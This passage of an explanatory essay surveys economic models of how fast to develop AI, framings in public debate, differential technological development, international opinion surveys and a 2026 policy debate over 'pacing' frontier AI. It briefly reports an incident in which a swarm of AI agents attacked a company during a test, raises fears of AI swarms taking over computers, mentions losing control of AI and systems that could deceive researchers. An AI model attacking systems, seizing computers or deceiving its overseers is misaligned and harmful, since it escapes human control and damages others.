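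The regulator sets the cap at the pace it would choose if it controlled the technology itself, using only what it knows. Suppose that pace would double the number of people using a company's AI system this year. The company can't exceed the cap, but it can expand more slowly. If it stops at half the permitted increase, its own tests have probably revealed a problem. The company gains more than society does from success and loses less from failure, so if even the company wants to hold back, doing so is in society's interest too.

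A regulator might be tempted to change the rules later, and companies might try to exploit this. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that, among the policies with the best guaranteed outcome, an adaptive speed limit is the only one the regulator would always want to keep. The finding also holds if extra time lets people reduce the technology's harms as well as learn about them.

They do not say what the limit should be, and it could permit very rapid growth if early evidence were good. The proof also assumes one company and a regulator that can enforce the limit, so it does not cover two countries that each fear the other will ignore the limit. Gradual expansion also does not help much against a system that could cause a global disaster the first time anyone ran it.

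### A ceiling on risk and a deadline for delay

Some proposals for slowing AI include promises to keep the monthly risk of disaster below a ceiling and to avoid delaying progress so long that a rival country takes the lead. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) asks when a government can keep both promises.

The numbers are judgments by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. It estimates that, at full speed, AI would take 18 months to go from automating all software engineering to outperforming top experts at virtually everything, with a 75 per cent chance that people permanently lose control of it in that time. A rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped, so no stage of development can be delayed by more than 12 months.

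1. Without any safety research, the final system would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows. Researchers therefore have to halve the danger nearly six times.
2. If the leading laboratory used all its computing power for safety research, each halving would take 2.9 months, or about 17 months in total.
3. The laboratory has at most 30 months, the original 18 plus the 12 months of permitted delay.
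4. If safety research turned out to be less than 57 per cent as productive as Gan assumes, no plan could keep both promises.

Gan's solution is to spend the first year entirely on safety research and then follow the original development path a year late. Computing power quadruples during that year, so the laboratory can match its original pace with an eighth of its chips instead of half and use the rest for more safety research. This plan keeps both promises if safety research is at least 69 per cent as productive as assumed. At that level, it reduces the chance of disaster from 75 to 8 per cent. Customers lose 13 per cent of the value of AI services over five years, and get nothing for the first two.

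A one-year delay therefore achieves a great deal, largely because the assumed starting risk is so high. Gan notes that median estimates in surveys of AI researchers are only 5 to 10 per cent. If the starting risk were lower and the ceiling fell in proportion, customers would give up the same services for a much smaller gain in safety.

Gan's plan pauses at the start, whereas Bostrom would pause at the end. Gan assumes that safety research is equally productive throughout and that its lessons carry over to later systems. If researchers could learn little from weaker systems, a later pause might be better. But if development runs at full speed, most of the danger comes in the final three months, and a pause that began after the risk had passed the ceiling would come too late to keep the first promise. The choice between the two plans depends on how well safety lessons from today's AI apply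 to its successors, which nobody has measured.

### Which assumptions drive the results

The last column shows how the result changes when its main assumption does.

| Model | Result | Main assumption | If the assumption changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Astronomical Waste* | One point less extinction risk is worth 10 million years of delay | Future people count, and waiting is safe | If only living people count, such a delay helps none of them |
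| Binder | Wait 25 years if AI risk starts at 10% and falls by a tenth a year | Other dangers add 0.08% a year | At 0.01% a year, wait 44 years |
| Bostrom, now or never | Launch if the risk is below 97% | Everyone gains 1,400 years of life, and distant years count fully | With 60 years, 33%; with 3% discounting, 44% |
| Bostrom, best wait | Usually less than ten years | Only people alive today count | Giving up a tenth of life expectancy for future people can double the wait |
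| Bostrom, late pause | Hurry at first, then pause for months or a few years | Researchers learn fastest from the finished system | If the system can deceive them, hurrying is dangerous |
| Jones (2024) | Run AI for 40 years if γ is 1, or 4.5 years if γ is 2 | AI brings only higher consumption | If AI halves death rates, a 25% risk can be acceptable at any γ |
| Jones (2025) | Spend at least 1% of output on safety | Spending lowers the risk | If it achieves nothing, save the money |
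| Acemoglu and Lensman | Adopt slowly, then speed up | Waiting reveals the danger | If only use reveals it, waiting teaches nothing |
| Koh and Sanguanmoo | Cap the speed and adjust the cap | One regulator can enforce it | With rival countries, the proof does not apply |
| Gan | A year's delay cuts the risk from 75% to 8% | Safety research is at least 69% as productive as in the main scenario | Below 57%, no plan meets both the ceiling and the deadline |

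## How the trade-off is framed in public debate

Politicians and executives usually describe the choice about AI in simpler terms than hazard rates and utility functions, and each description leaves out something that the models had to include.

### A dial from slow to fast

Public debate most often places AI progress on a scale from slow and safe to fast and risky. Jacob Coxon, a safety researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, framed it this way in a post accusing Anthropic and OpenAI of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives" (quoted in ABC News, *OpenAI CEO calls for AI pacing*, 2026).

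Some supporters of AI also frame the debate as a choice between speeding up and slowing down, but they see slowing down as the greater risk. *AI acceleration* ends with the warning that slowing AI progress "may be the biggest risk of all". It relies on Trammell and Aschenbrenner's argument that moving faster can shorten the time spent in danger, which fails if hurrying makes each new step much more dangerous.

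Describing the trade-off as a dial also leaves out most real policies. The same article lists proposals for better security at AI laboratories and an international agreement to stop dangerous AI from spreading, which are mainly about how people build AI and who gets it.

The forum post *Safe Stasis Fallacy* discusses the writer Louis Anslow's complaint that people tend to treat stagnation as safer than acceleration. They wrongly assume that society will stay the same if technology does. The post's main example is the campaign against nuclear power. Demand for electricity kept growing, and coal supplied much of it, though the campaigners had not asked for coal. For the same amount of electricity, coal kills hundreds of times as many people as nuclear power, mostly through air pollution.

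*The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, a forum post, also mentions the more recent case of Germany. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, the German government announced a three-month moratorium on nuclear energy, and the country eventually closed all its reactors. The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschênes and Akshaya Jha estimated in 2019 that the switch, mainly to coal and imported power, was causing about 1,100 extra deaths a year.

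The example applies to AI only if something worse would replace the AI that people stopped building. That could happen if a careful company stopped and a careless one took its customers, or if one country stopped and another continued in secret. If everyone stopped, people would keep using existing models. *Safe Stasis Fallacy* warns that those models would still spread disinformation and automate jobs, without the extra productivity that could pay for a basic income. But most of this harm would also happen if development continued, so it is a reason to regulate existing AI whether or not anyone builds new models.

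*Safe Stasis Fallacy* calls the choice between progress and stasis a "risk-risk tradeoff" and accepts that stasis is sometimes safer. A reader who replied to the post thought that public opposition was partly what had made nuclear power so safe. AI also differs from nuclear power because nobody knows whether the next AI systems will be more dangerous than whatever people would use instead, whereas coal was already killing people when the campaigns against nuclear power began.

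### Counting delay as deaths

In his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* of October 2023, Marc Andreessen claimed that any slowing of AI will cost lives, and that letting people die when AI could have saved them is "a form of murder". He assumed that AI can save lives "if we let it", as quoted in Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023).

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, recalled that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure only a few years later. If AI would bring such a cure, delaying it by a year would mean a year of deaths that the cure could have prevented.

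However, Andreessen counted only the deaths that slowing AI down would cause. Fortune (2023) asked about the lives that AI might end, and whether anyone was seriously proposing to slow it down in science and medicine. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a new AI system would prevent a million deaths a year. Delaying it by a year would then lead to 500,000 more deaths on average. But if the delay also lowered by one in 10,000 the chance of a disaster that kills all eight billion people, it would prevent 800,000 deaths on average. Bostrom's comparison of AI with risky surgery is more careful than Andreessen's claim, because it includes the chance that the operation kills the patient.

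The benefits are uncertain too. In the Kenyan and Nigerian trials described earlier, AI improved clinicians' notes without making patients measurably healthier. Future systems may do far better, but a delay leads to deaths only if the AI would have worked and reached the people who needed it.

Drug regulators have faced this problem for decades. In 1960 Frances Kelsey of the US Food and Drug Administration refused to approve thalidomide, a sedative that doctors in other countries gave to pregnant women, because she wanted better evidence that it was safe. The drug caused severe birth defects in about 10,000 babies worldwide, but very few in the United States. The same agency later took years longer than British regulators to approve beta blockers for heart disease. That delay probably led to deaths, and critics put the number in the thousands. In both cases, officials had to decide before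 they knew whether waiting would save lives.

### Choosing which technologies come first

Bostrom's idea of delaying dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones dates from 2002, when he called it differential technological development. Jonas Sandbrink and colleagues developed the idea in a 2022 paper that describes three kinds of technology worth speeding up:

- safety technologies, which make a risky technology itself less likely to cause harm
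- defensive technologies, which limit the damage it can do
- substitutes, which provide the same benefit with less danger, as nuclear power could have done for coal

Suppose that in ten years a small laboratory will be able to engineer a virus that could kill millions, and that in fifteen years manufacturers will be able to produce a vaccine against any new virus before it spreads far. If each year of the five-year gap carries a 2 per cent chance that somebody releases such a virus, the total risk is about 10 per cent. Delaying both technologies by a decade postpones the risk but doesn't reduce it, because the gap is still five years. Developing both twice as fast shortens the gap to two and a half years and halves the risk. But if the vaccines arrive three years sooner and the ability to engineer viruses arrives three years later, the vaccines come first and there is no gap.

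Governments could get the vaccines sooner by paying for factories before they need them. The first Covid-19 vaccine was authorised about 11 months after the virus's genetic sequence was published, and the vaccine coalition CEPI wants to cut this to 100 days for the next pandemic. Governments could hold back the dangerous research by requiring companies that sell DNA to check their orders for sequences from deadly viruses.

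Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed a similar idea in 2023, called "defensive acceleration", or d/acc. He wants faster progress on technologies that make it easier to defend than to attack, such as air filters that remove viruses, software that is hard to hack and tools for checking claims online. People who can protect themselves have less need of a powerful government, so his approach might avoid the surveillance that Bostrom thought a vulnerable world could require. In 2025 Buterin also suggested preparing a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two, in case defence needed time to catch up.

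The main objection is that protective and dangerous technologies are hard to separate. In 2018 Canadian scientists described how they had rebuilt horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from DNA they had ordered by mail. They wanted a better smallpox vaccine, but the method could also help someone recreate smallpox. Similarly, AI researchers developed reinforcement learning from human feedback partly to make AI safer. The technique, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, then helped make ChatGPT so useful that other companies rushed to compete with it.

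Some protective technologies, such as air filters, are of almost no use to someone planning an attack. General-purpose AI is one of the hardest to limit to defence, because a model that is good at biology can help both someone designing a vaccine and someone engineering a virus. Developers cannot build a model that is good only at defence, so they may have to control who uses their models and for what.

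### Who gets a say

Opinions on how much risk from AI is acceptable differ a great deal between countries. In a 2024 Ipsos survey, 83 per cent of people in China, 80 per cent in Indonesia and 77 per cent in Thailand thought that AI products and services had more benefits than drawbacks. Only 40 per cent agreed in Canada, 39 per cent in the United States and 36 per cent in the Netherlands.

Ipsos did its survey online, so its respondents in poorer countries were more urban, educated and well-off than the population as a whole. A 2025 survey of 25 countries by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, shows that national wealth explains only part of the difference between countries. Half of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 16 per cent of people in South Korea, which is also rich. About half of adults in the United States, Germany, France and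 Japan had heard a lot about AI, compared with 14 per cent in India and 12 per cent in Kenya.

Pew's survey included no countries from the World Bank's low-income group. These questions also didn't cover whether people would accept a risk of extinction in return for faster growth. Someone in Jakarta who likes AI products might still want companies to develop superintelligence more slowly, especially since she would keep the tools she already uses during a pause.

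Governments of poor countries have also had little part in making the rules. A United Nations advisory body found in 2024 that seven countries belonged to all seven of the major international AI governance initiatives it examined, while 118 countries, mostly in the developing world, belonged to none. Andreessen and Amodei both mention poverty when they describe what AI could achieve, but they present the poor as beneficiaries and hardly ever as people with a say in whether to take the risk.

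The governments with the most influence over how fast AI develops are not widely trusted to regulate it. In the typical country Pew surveyed, 37 per cent of people trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively and 27 per cent trusted China, compared with 53 per cent for the European Union.

### The pacing debate of 2026

In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" (quoted in Fortune, 2026) and asked the American government to support an international effort to develop such tools. They wanted a way to slow development if needed but, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* noted, did not ask for a stop or a pause.

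AI labs turned to governments because no company can slow down alone without losing ground to its competitors, as Axios reported in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

Amodei went further in September. He thought the 2023 calls for a pause had made little sense, because studying the models of the time to learn about dangerous AI was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He had since changed his mind about speed because AI had begun to accelerate its own development and because, in July, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable swarm could take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

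He wrote that if slowing down gained "an extra year or two" before AI reached critical levels of capability, researchers could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed putting outside evaluators inside AI companies, having companies in democratic countries agree on limits, and then seeking an agreement with authoritarian governments. He called this "pacing" and said that training and technical progress would continue.

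Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed. According to ABC News, he wanted to stop AI's capabilities from getting "ahead of alignment and monitoring" and saw no need to wait for new laws. But Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, ETV Bharat reported, and he pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns.

President Donald Trump rejected a slowdown. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* that he allowed that guardrails were possible, but blamed "negative forces" for raising dangers that "won't happen". His main argument was that "whoever wins with AI wins", and he wanted to stay ahead of China. This again puts the choice on a single scale from slow to fast, with fast as the safe end because the danger is that a rival wins. It leaves out the possibility that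 the winner may be unable to control what it has built.

Vice President JD Vance told reporters that AI companies begging for regulation felt like "a bit of a Trojan horse". His suspicion is reasonable, since strict rules can keep out smaller competitors, but a company can gain from a rule that also makes people safer. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, described Amodei's plan as an attempt to preserve Washington's "monopolistic hegemony" in AI, as quoted in Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Amodei had given some grounds for that reading by combining his proposal with tighter limits on selling advanced chips to China.

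In *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, Garekar (2026) thought significant American safety legislation was unlikely before a major incident. According to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*, the Democrats' sweeping victories in the November midterm elections then made a law more likely.

On 30 November, Amodei (2026) set out in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* what such a law should contain. Companies would have to assess the risks of their models, accept outside testing and admit independent evaluators. They would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to develop its successors, and a government agency could lengthen the wait. The waiting period is differential development applied to a single model, because it would restrict the model's use in building stronger AI but not in, say, medical research.

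Amodei also rejected the view that AI is a throw of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster, which is how the Russian roulette model treats new inventions. He believes developers can make the risks very small through the right choices. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complained that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. Amodei has a financial interest in the answer, since Anthropic had sold shares to the public two weeks earlier.

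On the same day, Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. In an accompanying post, quoted in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman wrote that society would soon have to decide how much smarter than people AI should be. He also wrote that he loved technological acceleration "but I love people more". He did not explain how society would decide, or whether "society" meant Americans or everyone.

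The Trump administration has so far relied on a voluntary accord that six technology companies signed in September. On 3 December it announced deadlines for the signatories, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They are to hire outside auditors by the end of 2026 and have minimum internal controls in place a month later. The deadlines do not limit how fast the companies can develop AI.

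### How much delay people are asking for

The proposed measures would delay AI much less than the word "slowdown" suggests. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) used the AI Futures Project's forecasting model to estimate that a 60- to 90-day waiting period would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. For the 14-day version that Anthropic has promised to try, the estimated delays are about two weeks and four weeks, respectively, if the company keeps to it throughout.

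Anthropic also delayed training a new model by at least six weeks. Lifland estimates that this delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the company's other research continues, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher. All these estimates are very uncertain, but they suggest that the waiting period alone would provide only a small part of the extra year or two that Amodei wants.

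Lifland wants a delay of many years. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, then try to negotiate an international slowdown with China. If China seemed determined to race regardless, he would resume development, but only as fast as needed to stay ahead. He would also end the pause if researchers became confident that they could build superintelligence safely. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* describes a call for a ban on superintelligence that more than 50,000 people had signed. Even that call allows the ban to be lifted once scientists broadly agree that superintelligence is safe and the public strongly supports it.

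Almost everyone in this debate is therefore arguing about a delay of weeks, months or years, during which other technologies would keep advancing. Under the growth models described earlier, such a delay is far too short to cause stagnation, unless a temporary measure became permanent.

OpenAI's proposal is an exception because its limit on how far AI may surpass people has no end date. Altman expects the limit to rise as safety improves and people become more capable, but it could stay in place for a long time. Even then, the limit need not cause stagnation, because AI could do the work of a growing number of human researchers without being much smarter than they are.
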